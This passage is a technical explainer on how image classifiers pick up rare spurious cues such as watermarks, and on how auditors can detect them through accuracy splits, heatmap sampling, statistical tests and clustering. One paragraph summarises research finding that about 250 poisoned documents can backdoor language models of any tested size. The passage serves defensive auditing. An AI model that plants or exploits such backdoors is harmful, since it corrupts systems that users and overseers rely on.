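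This changed accuracy on the training images by up to 11.96 percentage points for images that contradict the usual background, such as landbirds on water, and by at most 2.15 points for images that fit the pattern. Accuracy on test images of the contradicting groups stayed relatively stable, which suggests that the channels had stored particular training images rather than a general ability to recognise birds. The size of the effect is plausible because, before the change, the network was 12 to 13 points more accurate on the contradicting groups in training than in testing.

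The cue in this study is common, and the network memorised the exceptions to it, so the result is not direct evidence about whether a network memorises a rare cue. It does suggest that a few counterexamples may protect less than the least-squares formula implies. Once a network has memorised a watermarked boat as a special case, the residual on that image is close to zero, so the image no longer reduces the weight on the watermark. Finding three or four watermarked images in other classes should therefore give an auditor little reassurance.

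The spurious score can distinguish a network that has learned a cue from one that has only memorised the image containing it. A network that has only memorised one odd picture of a zero will classify that picture correctly, but adding the picture's pattern to other images will not change its predictions. If adding the pattern to images the network has never seen raises the probability it assigns to "zero", the network has learned the pattern.

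### Number or proportion

Datasets vary enormously in size, so it matters whether a model learns a cue because 57 images contain it or because 1.1% of them do. The image classifier experiments above can't show which explanation is right. Yang and colleagues varied the number of altered images in collections of 50,000 and 60,000, so the number and the proportion rose together.

In the least-squares model, the effect depends on the proportion of images that contain the cue. If $k$ of $N$ images contain it, the effect is determined by $\gamma S = kS/N$. If the 57 watermarked horses were part of a dataset a hundred times as large, and $S$ were still 1,000, the effect would drop from 92% of $r$ to 10%. It would drop because, with noise, the weight can add error on each additional image without a watermark.

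But some cues have practically no noise. An unusual string of characters either occurs in a text or doesn't. If $\sigma^2$ is zero, extra clean examples add no error, and the only question is whether training goes on long enough. Suppose that the procedure updates the weight after every example with a learning rate $\eta$. Each encounter with the cue then closes a fixed fraction $\eta s^2$ of the remaining gap between $ws$ and $r$, so after $k$ encounters the learned effect is

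$$ws = r\,\bigl[1 - (1 - \eta s^2)^k\bigr].$$

This formula does not include the size of the dataset. If $\eta s^2$ is 0.05, ten encounters produce 40% of $r$ and fifty produce 92%, however many clean examples come in between. This again assumes that the core features do not change $r$ in the meantime.

The best evidence comes from language models and from cues that people planted on purpose. A *backdoor* is a cue planted in the training data to make the model behave in a particular way whenever the cue appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They found that 250 planted documents had a similar effect at every size, even though these made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest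 model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, they saw no successful backdoor. When they fine-tuned existing models, the number of planted examples again mattered much more than the proportion.

This is strong evidence that a low percentage offers no protection against some cues. The evidence applies only partly to accidental cues in photographs. Someone who plants a cue can make it distinctive and exclusive and attach it to behaviour that nothing else in the data would explain, which makes both $S$ and $r$ large. An accidental watermark may be faint, vary in position, or appear on images that are easy for the model. But a printed copyright line that always looks the same is more like an unusual string of characters than water or autumn leaves are. For marks like that, an auditor should note the number of images with the cue as well as their share, and should not dismiss a hundred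 of them because the dataset has millions.

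## Reading accuracy figures when a cue is rare

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. In PASCAL VOC 2007, the training and test images are two halves of one collection, so the watermark appears on about a fifth of the horse images in each half. The shortcut gives the right answer on the watermarked test horses and has almost no effect on images without a watermark. It would give wrong answers on watermarked images of cars or dogs, but both halves seem to contain almost none. The shortcut therefore causes no visible errors on the test set and may even raise the score a little.

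### How much a cue can add to recall

Suppose a model finds a share $a$ of the horses without help from the cue, and that the horses with the cue (a share $p$) are otherwise as easy to recognise as the rest. If $b$ is the share of cue-bearing horses that the model finds with the cue's help, its recall is

$$(1-p)\,a + p\,b = a + p\,(b-a) \le a + p\,(1-a).$$

The cue can add at most $p(1-a)$, because it makes no difference on horses that the model would have found anyway. Taking $a = 0.75$ as an illustration, the 274 test horses in PASCAL VOC 2007 would give these figures:

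| Class prevalence $p$ | Test horses with the cue | Highest possible recall | Extra horses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55 | 80% | 14 |
| 0.015 | 4 | 75.4% | 1 |

A recall of 75% on 274 horses has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/274}$, or 2.6 percentage points. A gain of 5 points is about two standard errors, and a gain of 0.4 points is far too small to detect. Even the 5-point gain is hard to spot, because an auditor sees only the final 80% and has no copy of the model that never learned the cue to compare it with. That gain is about 14 more correct answers, which raise accuracy across all 4,952 test images by 0.3 points.

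The bound is looser if the cue is on difficult images, from which a model also learns the cue most strongly. If the model would find only 30% of the watermarked horses without the mark, the mark could add as much as $0.2 \times 0.7$, or 14 points, though the gain can never exceed $p$.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, measured such a gain on handwritten digits. They gave about 20% of the images of one digit a distinctive colour, left everything else white, and trained small convolutional networks on these images. Accuracy was about 99% on test digits coloured at the same rate, roughly 0.02 percentage points higher than on test digits with no colour. This gain is close to the bound. A tenth of the images show the chosen digit, a fifth of those are coloured, and the network would otherwise misclassify about one in a hundred of the coloured images,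 so the colour could add at most $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.01$, or 0.02 points.

When Anders and colleagues coloured every test image, some networks did only slightly worse, while others dropped to 10%, the score for assigning all ten digits to one class. The ordinary test could not have revealed this difference. They also point out that a successful repair should lower the measured accuracy, since the repaired model no longer benefits from the cue. Picking the model with the highest test score therefore tends, very slightly, to favour models with the shortcut.

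### False positives after deployment

The detector makes more errors when images of other classes carry the cue. If a share $q$ of the images without horses has the watermark, and the watermark flips the prediction from "no horse" to "horse" on a share $h$ of those, the false positive rate rises by $qh$. On the original test set, $q$ is close to zero. But suppose someone runs the detector on a photo agency's archive, where 10% of the pictures without horses have the same watermark. If 90% of those flip, the false positive rate rises by 9 percentage points.

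This increase also applies to a much larger group of pictures. Out of 1,000 pictures with the same share of horses as PASCAL VOC, 57 show a horse and 943 do not. At $p = 0.2$ and $a = 0.75$, the cue helps the detector find at most three more horses but adds 85 false alarms. If the detector previously raised a false alarm on 2% of the pictures without a horse, its precision would fall from 69% to 31%.

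Neither $p$ nor $a$ appears in $qh$. A lower class prevalence makes the model less likely to learn the cue strongly, which would reduce $h$. But once the model has learned the cue, a tiny gain on the test set doesn't indicate that the harm will be small.

Bird feeders are a naturally occurring spurious cue in ImageNet. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found a feeder in 15% of the hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%. They then collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four ImageNet classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Some of these show bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. They conclude that monitoring test performance cannot detect this kind of error and that people will probably notice it only after deployment.

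They contrast the feeder with a jet of water, which appears in pictures of both fireboats and fountains but more often with fireboats. Classifiers mistake many fountains for fireboats, and these errors show up in an ordinary test set because it contains fountains with water jets. An ordinary test set reveals fewer such errors when a cue is more exclusive to one class.

### Accuracy by class and cue

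The obvious next step is to split the test images by whether they carry the cue as well as by class. For the horse watermark, this gives four groups. The counts assume the 20% estimate and perfect exclusivity:

| Test images | Number | Effect of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Horse, watermark | 55 | Higher recall |
| Horse, no watermark | 219 | None, or slightly lower recall |
| No horse, watermark | 0 | False positives |
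| No horse, no watermark | 4,678 | Almost none |

The gain is much easier to see when recall is measured separately for horses with and without the watermark. If the detector finds all 55 watermarked horses and 75% of the others, the difference is 25 points, or about four standard errors. The same 14 extra horses raised overall recall by only 5 points. The comparison is not conclusive, since one photographer's horses may be easier to recognise. At $p = 0.015$ the comparison is useless because there are only four watermarked horses, and a detector that finds 75% of all horses would find all four by luck about a third of the time.

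The third group matters most, but it is empty. Re-sorting the existing test images cannot fill it, so someone has to find such images elsewhere or make them by adding the cue. Cue-inserted accuracy is measured on images made this way. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, it fell while clean accuracy stayed steady. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) likewise reports results on clean images, on the same images with a watermark, and on both together. Its confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones, shows that the watermark shifts predictions to the class "rook".

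An inserted cue can lower accuracy even for a network that never learned it, as the strongest noise pattern did in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The confusion matrix helps here because it shows whether the errors concentrate on the class that had the cue in training. In the coloured-digit experiments, colouring every test image lowered accuracy for all the networks, including one whose errors did not concentrate on the digit that had been coloured in training.

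Which images get the cue also matters. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding watermarks to varying shares of the zebra images. Accuracy on clean and watermarked test sets differed by only 3.6 points when 25% of the training zebras had a watermark, but the gap grew to 50 points at higher shares. Their method for summarising heatmaps picked out the watermark when the share was about 15% or more.

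However, they report that a network relying on the mark alone would score 100% on the watermarked test set, which is possible only if the horses in it have no mark. The difference therefore measures how much the mark helps the network recognise zebras. The mark can only correct errors the network would otherwise make, so a network that already recognises nearly every zebra will show a small difference however strongly it responds to the mark. Testing on watermarked horses would have been more sensitive.

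#### A rare group in a high average

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, give an unusually clear case of a good average that conceals a bad result. They made a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object, for example a fire hydrant next to a sedan or a cow next to a truck. The two cues vary independently, so both are wrong in only 0.25% of the training images. A ResNet-50 gave these results:

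| Background | Object | Share of training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | about 99% |
| Contradicts | Matches | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Matches | Contradicts | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Contradicts | Contradicts | 0.25% | 28.4% |

The average, weighted by how common the groups are, is 97.6%. The network is wrong on more than two thirds of the images in the last group, but this lowers the average by less than 0.2 points because a group's errors count only in proportion to its size. The same arithmetic applies to the horse watermark, although the cue is rare in that case, whereas here the cues are common and the exceptions are rare.

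Li and colleagues could make this table because they had added the cues themselves and knew which images had which. For an ordinary dataset, someone must first suspect a particular cue and then label the test images for it. Accuracy by class and cue can therefore confirm a suspicion and measure its consequences, but it can't reveal a cue nobody has suspected. Breaking accuracy down by class alone doesn't require knowing the cues, but it gives only one figure for all horses, with or without the cue.

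### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

Researchers have studied the Chinese watermark on ImageNet's carton photographs in much more detail than the one on the horses. It runs across the middle of many training images and usually gives the name of a carton factory or one of its employees. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, or about 1,281 per class. A watermark on half of the carton images would therefore be on 0.05% of the training images, and a watermark on all of them would be on 0.1%.

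None of the 50 carton images in the validation set, which researchers normally use for testing, has the watermark, so the cue did not help there. Li and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 recognised 48% of these cartons, against 76% of all validation images, and attributed the low figure to the missing watermark. They may be right, but cartons could also be hard to recognise for other reasons, and many auditors would have accepted that second explanation and stopped investigating.

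They then created ImageNet-W by putting a semi-transparent line of Chinese characters across the middle of all 50,000 validation images. The mark raised the share of cartons that the ResNet-50 recognised from 48% to 88%, a gain of 40 points out of a possible 52. If half of the validation cartons had carried the mark, carton recall would have risen by about 20 points, but accuracy over all 50,000 images would have risen by only 0.02 points.

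On the other classes, the mark did harm. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average fall across all the models in the comparison was 10.7 points, but many of these were versions of ResNet-50, and the larger models lost much less:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Change with watermark | Change for cartons | Change in average "carton" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
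| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | +0.43 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 | +0.35 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |

All changes are in percentage points. The four models below ResNet-50 are vision transformers, a newer type of network. MAE first learns to fill in hidden parts of images, SWAG learns from 3.6 billion Instagram images, and CLIP learns to match images with their captions.

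The fall in overall accuracy, which people quote most often, is a poor measure of this shortcut. The ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but its average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.56 points. The two changes should have been similar if the whole loss came from misclassifying other images as cartons. The rest of the loss presumably comes from errors in favour of other classes and from lettering that covers part of the object.

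The mark's wording also made a large difference. Li and colleagues used the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times in a row, partly because it had a larger effect than the alternatives. With six other texts in five languages, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 2.7 to 12.3 points, so the headline figure is close to a worst case.

The change in accuracy on cartons is a more specific measure of the cue's effect, because text that was merely a distraction would not help a model recognise them. By this measure, the large models were affected too. The MAE model lost only 3.5 points overall, but the mark helped it recognise 15 more of the 50 cartons. The cue seems to have been too weak to override a clear view of a goldfish but strong enough to decide between "carton" and a similar kind of box. Small differences between models mean little here, because with only 50 images a difference of 8 points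 is just four cartons.

The version of CLIP in the table was never trained on ImageNet's labels. It learned from LAION-2B, about two billion captioned images from the web, where Li and colleagues also found cartons with watermarks. A larger and more varied dataset does not remove a cue if the cue comes from how carton factories publish their pictures.

### Other classes that respond to watermarks

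Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for effects on classes other than "carton" in 20 pretrained ImageNet networks. They copied 998 images and added seven random characters to each copy as a mark, in a random place. For each of a network's 1,000 class scores, they calculated the area under the curve (AUC), here the probability that a randomly chosen marked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. If the mark has no effect on a score, the AUC is 0.5. If marked images almost always score higher than unmarked ones, it is near 1.

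Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than Latin letters, Hindi characters or numerals. The other three had their strongest effects on the scores for classes that involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters also raised the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no obvious connection with writing. In GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters, and in some networks the characters consistently lowered certain scores.

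A watermark can raise a class's score on nearly every image and still leave it below the score of the right class, so the AUC results do not mean that a watermark makes GoogLeNet confuse images with 285 different classes. Classes also share the network's internal features, so a detector for Chinese characters that helps with cartons can affect other classes. A high AUC for "broom" therefore does not show that many broom pictures in the training set have watermarks.

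Some marks have little effect on accuracy. Anders and colleagues added several real marks to validation images from 100 ImageNet classes. A watermark from garbage truck pictures and a small logo from the bottom right corner of many carton pictures each hardly changed the accuracy of their VGG16 model. But a cutting pattern from the "jigsaw puzzle" class, which covers much of the image, made accuracy collapse.

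### Newer models

The ImageNet-W results date from 2022 and the experiments in *Mark My Words* from early 2023, and both cover networks that are now old. The trend within them is encouraging, but accuracy doesn't reliably show which models depend less on spurious cues. Neuhaus and colleagues tested this with 100 cues, including the bird feeder. For each cue, they gathered 75 photographs that show it without the class, then calculated how often a real test image of the class scores higher than one of these photographs. This is again an AUC, but now the ideal is 1.

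Three versions of one large network, ConvNeXt-L, show the problem:

| Training before ImageNet | Accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ImageNet-21k (a larger set of labelled images) | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| LAION-2B (captioned web images) | 87.8% | 0.879 |

The most accurate model depends more on the cues than the second most accurate. A model called EVA had the highest accuracy in the main comparison, 89.8%, but its AUC of 0.919 was practically the same as that of a much smaller vision transformer with 86.0% accuracy. These values probably make the models look somewhat worse than they would on typical photographs of feeders or graffiti, because the test pictures were limited to those that at least two of four classifiers had already got wrong.

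*SwordBench* (2026) is more recent but tests a different kind of mark. It writes the name of a wrong class, such as "church", across pictures from ten ImageNet classes. Some combinations of class and word lower accuracy significantly. But the researchers had first made the classifiers more sensitive to such text by training them on pictures marked with the name of the correct class. The drops therefore do not show how much a newer model relies on a watermark that was in its training data by accident.

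They are also weak evidence about the watermark on cartons, because networks react to the presence of that line of characters more than to its meaning. Nobody seems to have published ImageNet-W results for the large multimodal models of 2026.

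## How many images and explanations to inspect

Splitting accuracy by cue works only once someone suspects a cue. Heatmaps can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, but each heatmap describes a single input, so it can highlight a watermark only if that image has one. Four fifths of the horse images have no watermark, and on those the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlight riders, horses and hurdles, however strongly the classifier would react to the watermark.

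*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) describes an extreme case. A user receives a horse classifier that a third party trained on horse pictures with a copyright tag, and checks it on pictures without the tag. The predictions are right and the heatmaps highlight the horses. The shortcut shows only after deployment, when the classifier labels a tagged picture of a cat as a horse. More heatmaps of untagged pictures would not have revealed it. Linhardt and his co-authors expect this to happen often, because many people now use models whose training data they can't see. An auditor who has the training data, or test data from the same source, can at least work out how many images to inspect.

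### The chance of drawing an image with the cue

If a share $p$ of a class's images carry the cue, a random image lacks it with probability $1-p$, and $k$ random images all lack it with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of drawing at least one image with the cue is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For a 95% chance, $k$ must be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$, which is roughly $3/p$ when $p$ is small.

| Share of images with the cue | Example | Chance in 10 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
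|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57 of the 287 training horses | 89% | 14 |
| 0.028 | 8 of the 287 training horses | 25% | 106 |
| 0.015 | about 4 of the 287 training horses | 14% | 199 |
| 0.0114 | 57 of all 5,011 training images | 11% | 262 |

The first and last rows describe the same 57 watermarks. Drawing from the whole training set instead of the horse class raises the number of draws needed from 14 to 262, because the chance of finding a watermark then depends on its frequency in the dataset rather than its prevalence in the class. Drawing 14 images from each of the twenty classes requires about as many heatmaps, 280, and gives a 95% chance of finding a cue with a prevalence of 0.2 in whichever class it occurs. If the watermark were instead on a fifth of the sheep images, 19 in all, an auditor drawing from the whole training set would need 789 draws.

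The formula assumes that the same image can come up twice. An auditor who never repeats an image needs fewer draws, but the difference matters only when the sample is a large part of the class. With 57 marked horses out of 287, the auditor still needs 14 draws. With 4 out of 287, the number of draws falls from 214 to 151, which is more than half of the class.

By the same calculation, an auditor who sees nothing odd in ten random horse heatmaps can rule out, at 95% confidence, only cues present in more than 26% of the horse images. A hundred clean heatmaps lower that limit to 3%. Both figures assume that the auditor would recognise the cue on sight.

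### How many explanations people look at

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the input. The paper defines a budget $B$, the number of explanations someone is willing to look at. In its experiments with text, people saw 6 or 10 explanations at a time. Six random draws have a 74% chance of including a cue with a prevalence of 0.2, but only a 9% chance if the prevalence is 0.015.

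The paper's best-known demonstration showed people a classifier's predictions on ten images. The classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Five of the images had snow, so everyone saw the cue several times. The result is weak evidence of how well people would spot a cue that appears in one image in seventy.

In another of the experiments, people without training in machine learning took 3.6 minutes on average to go through ten text explanations and mark the words that a classifier should not use. At that pace, 14 explanations take 5 minutes and 199 take 72 minutes. An auditor could spend 72 minutes on one class, but doing so for every class would take 24 hours for the twenty classes of PASCAL VOC and about 1,200 hours for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Lapuschkin and colleagues call inspecting individual heatmaps laborious and say that it doesn't scale.

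Practitioners seem to work with small samples too. For *Handling Failures in Computer Vision Models*, Balayn and colleagues (2023) gave 18 practitioners a room classifier with several planted problems and asked how they would decide whether it was ready for use. Some of those who considered the model's features judged them by the overall shape of a few heatmaps. In earlier interviews for *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) found that people typically form a hypothesis from a single image and then check it on others. This is efficient once an image containing the cue has come up, which takes an average of 5 random draws at a prevalence of 0.2 and 67 at 0.015.

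### Seeing the cue and recognising it

A viewer can look straight at a highlighted watermark and not realise what it is. Let $d$ be the chance that the viewer recognises the cue on a heatmap of an image that carries it. Each draw then succeeds with probability $pd$ instead of $p$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-pd)^k.$$

At $p = 0.2$ and $d = 0.5$, a 95% chance of detecting the cue takes 29 draws, compared with 14 at $d = 1$. For small $p$, halving $d$ doubles the number of draws.

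Nobody has measured $d$ for the horse watermark. It presumably depends on how large the mark is and how blurred the heatmap is, and the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps are quite blurred. In the same project, Lapuschkin and colleagues went through their deep network's heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand and missed the padding shortcut for aeroplanes, even though they were experts who had already discovered the watermark. They later found the padding shortcut by clustering.

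The formula also treats each heatmap as an independent chance to recognise the cue, which is optimistic. Suppose that half of all viewers would recognise the watermark every time, while the other half would always mistake the bright corner for noise and ignore it. The average $d$ is still 0.5. But a single viewer now has at most a 50% chance of finding the cue, however many heatmaps they inspect, so adding a second viewer would help more than adding another hundred images.

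Viewers may also get worse at recognizing a cue as it gets rarer. Psychologists have studied this in visual search, for instance with X-ray images of luggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the first experiment of this kind found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images had one, but 30% when only 1% did. Those miss rates would lower $d$ in the formula from 0.93 to 0.7. At $p = 0.015$, a viewer with $d = 0.7$ needs 284 draws instead of 199.

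*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. Auditors get no such feedback, so the shift may be smaller in audits, and there were also signs that small studies exaggerate it. However, unlike an auditor searching for an unknown cue, the people in these experiments knew what they were looking for.

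### Choosing which images to inspect

The advantage of random sampling is that the formula applies to it. Other ways of choosing images can make a rare cue much easier or much harder to find.

#### Errors first

Most of the practitioners in the 2023 interviews started with the model's mistakes. One said, "The confusion matrix is where I start." Another reviewed the correct answers only after understanding the errors. A few never checked whether the model used sensible features, because they thought fixing the errors would also fix any problems with the features.

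Inspecting errors first tends to leave images with an exclusive cue until last. The watermark helps the classifier find marked horses, so they are rare among the horses it misses. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher for horses with the watermark than for those without, while the deep network's was largely unaffected. If the classifier finds all 55 marked test horses and 75% of the other 219, it misses about 55 horses, none of them marked, so an auditor could study all of these misses and learn nothing about the shortcut. The false alarms don't help either, because the test set seems to contain almost no watermarked images without horses.

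*Why Should I Trust You?* describes a classifier that distinguishes messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy, partly by using the word "Posting" in the message headers. The word appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are about atheism. A random sample of 13 training messages has a 95% chance of including the word. Yet the paper reports that participants in an earlier study of this dataset looked at many classification mistakes without noticing the problem. Looking at mistakes instead of random messages may be part of the reason, but the participants also had no explanations of the classifier's predictions.

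Starting with errors works better when other classes share the cue. The water jets that make classifiers mistake fountains for fireboats are easy to find this way.

#### Highest scores first

If a cue raises the score, images that carry it should be more common among the highest-scoring images. Suppose the scores of unmarked horse images follow a bell curve and the watermark raises a score by one standard deviation. At $p = 0.2$, 55% of the top-scoring tenth of horse images carry the watermark. At $p = 0.015$, about 6% of the top tenth carry it, almost four times the share in the whole class. Drawing from the top tenth instead of the whole class then cuts the number of images needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one watermark from 199 to about 50.

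Inspecting only the highest-scoring images assumes that the marked horses are otherwise as easy to classify as the rest. But a model learns a cue most strongly from hard images, and the cue may raise their scores only just above the threshold. The highest-scoring images would then be clear side views of horses with sensible heatmaps. An auditor can't know in advance whether the marked images are harder, so it is safer to sample correctly classified images from the whole range of scores.

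#### Varied explanations first

*Why Should I Trust You?* proposes choosing a set of explanations that covers as many of the model's important features as possible. For each input $i$ and feature $j$, let $W_{ij}$ be the size of the weight that the explanation gives to the feature. The importance of a feature is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i W_{ij}}.$$

The method then picks inputs one at a time. Each time, it takes the input whose explanation adds the most importance from features that no earlier pick has covered.

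Two parts of this method favour rare cues. First, the square root narrows the gap between common and rare features, so a mark on 1.5% of the images counts for 27% as much as an equally influential one on 20%, although it is thirteen times rarer. Second, once the selected examples cover the common features, those features add nothing more, so the method selects examples with rare features next. In one experiment, people compared two text classifiers by looking at six messages. Those who saw messages chosen this way were much better at picking the classifier that would do well on new data than those who saw random messages.

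The method needs features that can be compared across inputs. Words meet this requirement, but a highlighted patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, and the paper leaves images to future work. Clustering whole heatmaps is one way around this.

#### Averaged heatmaps

Averaging the heatmaps of a whole class produces one picture that includes the heatmaps of every image with the cue. This worked for the horse class, where the classifier's average heatmap was bright along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, while the deep network's was brightest around the centre.

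Averaging the heatmaps worked because the watermark is always in nearly the same place. If the cue raises relevance in a small area of the heatmap by $\Delta$, and a fraction $p$ of the images contain it, the average over $n$ images rises by $p\Delta$ there. Chance variation in that average is about $\tau/\sqrt{n}$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the area's relevance across unmarked images. With the 274 test horses and $\Delta = 3\tau$, chance variation is $0.06\tau$. At $p = 0.2$, the cue adds $0.6\tau$, ten times as much, so it is hard to miss. At $p = 0.015$, it adds only $0.045\tau$, which is less than the chance variation. The cue would also be missed at $p = 0.2$ if the mark were equally likely to be in any of twenty places, because each place would then gain only $0.03\tau$.

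Lapuschkin and colleagues stretched all the heatmaps to the same proportions before averaging them, so that the corners of portrait and landscape photographs lined up. Otherwise the watermark would have been spread over several places. An average heatmap shows which part of the image the model relies on, but not what is there. The average for boats was bright along the bottom too, because of the water, and someone had to look at individual images to tell water from a watermark.

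### Searching the data without a model

An auditor can also look for cues in the labelled data alone by testing which features go with which labels. This is easy if the auditor already suspects the watermark. Assuming the watermark appears only on horse images, all 57 marked training images show horses, compared with 5.7% of images overall. If the mark were unrelated to horses, the probability that all 57 would show horses would be about $0.057^{57}$, or less than $10^{-70}$.

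Without a suspicion, the auditor has to test many candidate features, and some will match a label by luck. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, developed a test of this kind for text. They argue that in a task which requires understanding language, no single word should reveal the label. For each word they calculate

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

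where $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected by chance. They applied it to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with three possible labels. Because they tested 28,000 words, they divided the permitted error rate of 1% by 28,000 (a *Bonferroni correction*), and they still found a very large number of words that went with one label too often.

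Earlier work ranked words by pointwise mutual information. When labels are equally common, this gives the same ranking as $\hat{p}$. A word that occurs once always has a $\hat{p}$ of 1 for some label, so the rarest words rank highest, and researchers had to remove them with arbitrary cutoffs. The $z$-test takes $n$ into account, as an auditor looking for rare cues needs to do.

However, the $z$-test relies on an approximation that holds only for large $n$, as Gardner and colleagues note, and it fails badly for a rare cue in a small class. With 10,000 candidate features and a permitted error rate of 5%, the corrected threshold is $0.05/10{,}000 = 5\times10^{-6}$, which corresponds to a $z$ of 4.4. A feature that occurs on just two images, both of horses, has a $z$ of 5.7 and would pass. But the exact probability that both images are of horses by chance is $0.057^2$, about 1 in 300, so about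 33 of 10,000 such features would pass by chance.

The exact calculation is just as simple. If horses make up a share $\pi$ of the images, the probability that $n$ images with an irrelevant feature all show horses is $\pi^n$. For $m$ candidates and an error rate $\alpha$, the auditor needs

$$n > \frac{\ln(m/\alpha)}{\ln(1/\pi)}.$$

With 10,000 candidates and $\alpha = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 4.3, so at least five exclusive images are needed. Six images are enough if one of them shows something other than a horse, but seven are not enough if two of them do. *CKBP v2* (2023) applied the $z$-test to a collection of commonsense statements and flagged 83 of 3,852 words. It left out words that occurred fewer than 20 times. That cutoff is sensible with the approximate formula, but on the PASCAL VOC horses it would discard a mark that appears in as many as 6.6% of the horse images.

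The number of candidates hardly matters. Each further exclusive image makes a coincidence about 17 times less likely, so even a million candidates require only six images. It matters much more whether the watermark is among the candidates. A program can list the words in a text, but nobody has a comparable list for photographs. An auditor who tests brightness, colours and object labels will test for "copyright line in the bottom left corner" only if they have thought of it.

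The test also flags many features that are not spurious. In photographs, unlike in the language tasks that Gardner and colleagues have in mind, single features such as hooves and manes should correlate with the label. Someone has to decide which of the flagged features are spurious, just as Anders and colleagues found that a person still has to judge which clusters of heatmaps show an artefact. Photographs from one event are also not independent. Five pictures from the same afternoon may share a fence, a sponsor's banner and similar lighting, all of which will look significant even though the five pictures amount to little more than one observation.

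For a moderately rare cue, the hard step is therefore identifying it as a candidate. Inspecting random heatmaps is a practical way to do this, and a mark on 57 horses, or even on 8, then passes the test easily. A very rare cue can appear in too few images to pass. If a cue appears in four images of one class and nowhere else, the probability of this happening by chance is $1.1\times10^{-5}$. That narrowly misses the threshold for 10,000 candidates, so a blind search would not report the cue.

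A heatmap can lower that threshold by suggesting one cue, which leaves the auditor with only one hypothesis to test. If the mark first turned up on one of the four horses, that image can't count as evidence, but the other three still have a chance probability of about 1 in 5,000. However, finding that first image takes about 150 heatmaps, even for a viewer who never overlooks the mark.

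## Grouping explanations to find a strategy used on few images

An auditor who looks at heatmaps one at a time has to recognise the cue from a single image and, if the cue is rare, may never see an image that contains it. A program can instead group similar heatmaps within a class, so that the auditor only looks at a few examples from each group. If a classifier relies on a watermark to recognise some horse images, the heatmaps of those images should look alike and end up in the same group. *Spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), the clustering method of Lapuschkin and colleagues, works this way. They call a recurring pattern in the heatmaps a prediction strategy, and a person decides which strategies are legitimate.

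### From heatmaps to groups

SpRAy handles one class at a time. For the 274 horse images in the PASCAL VOC test set, the steps are:

1. Compute a heatmap for "horse" for every image.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Every heatmap is now a list of 400 numbers, whatever the size and shape of the photograph.
3. Link each image to the $k$ images with the most similar heatmaps, as measured by the Euclidean distance between the lists. The number of neighbours $k$ is the logarithm of the number of images, so about 6 here.
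4. Compute the eigenvalues of the resulting graph of links and sort them from smallest to largest.
5. Count the eigenvalues before the first large jump (the *eigengap*). This is the number of groups.
6. Assign each image to a group and look at a few examples from each.

Steps 4 and 5 are easier to understand with a small thought experiment. Give each image $i$ a number $v_i$, then add up the squared differences across all links:

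$$\sum_{i,j\ \text{linked}} (v_i - v_j)^2.$$

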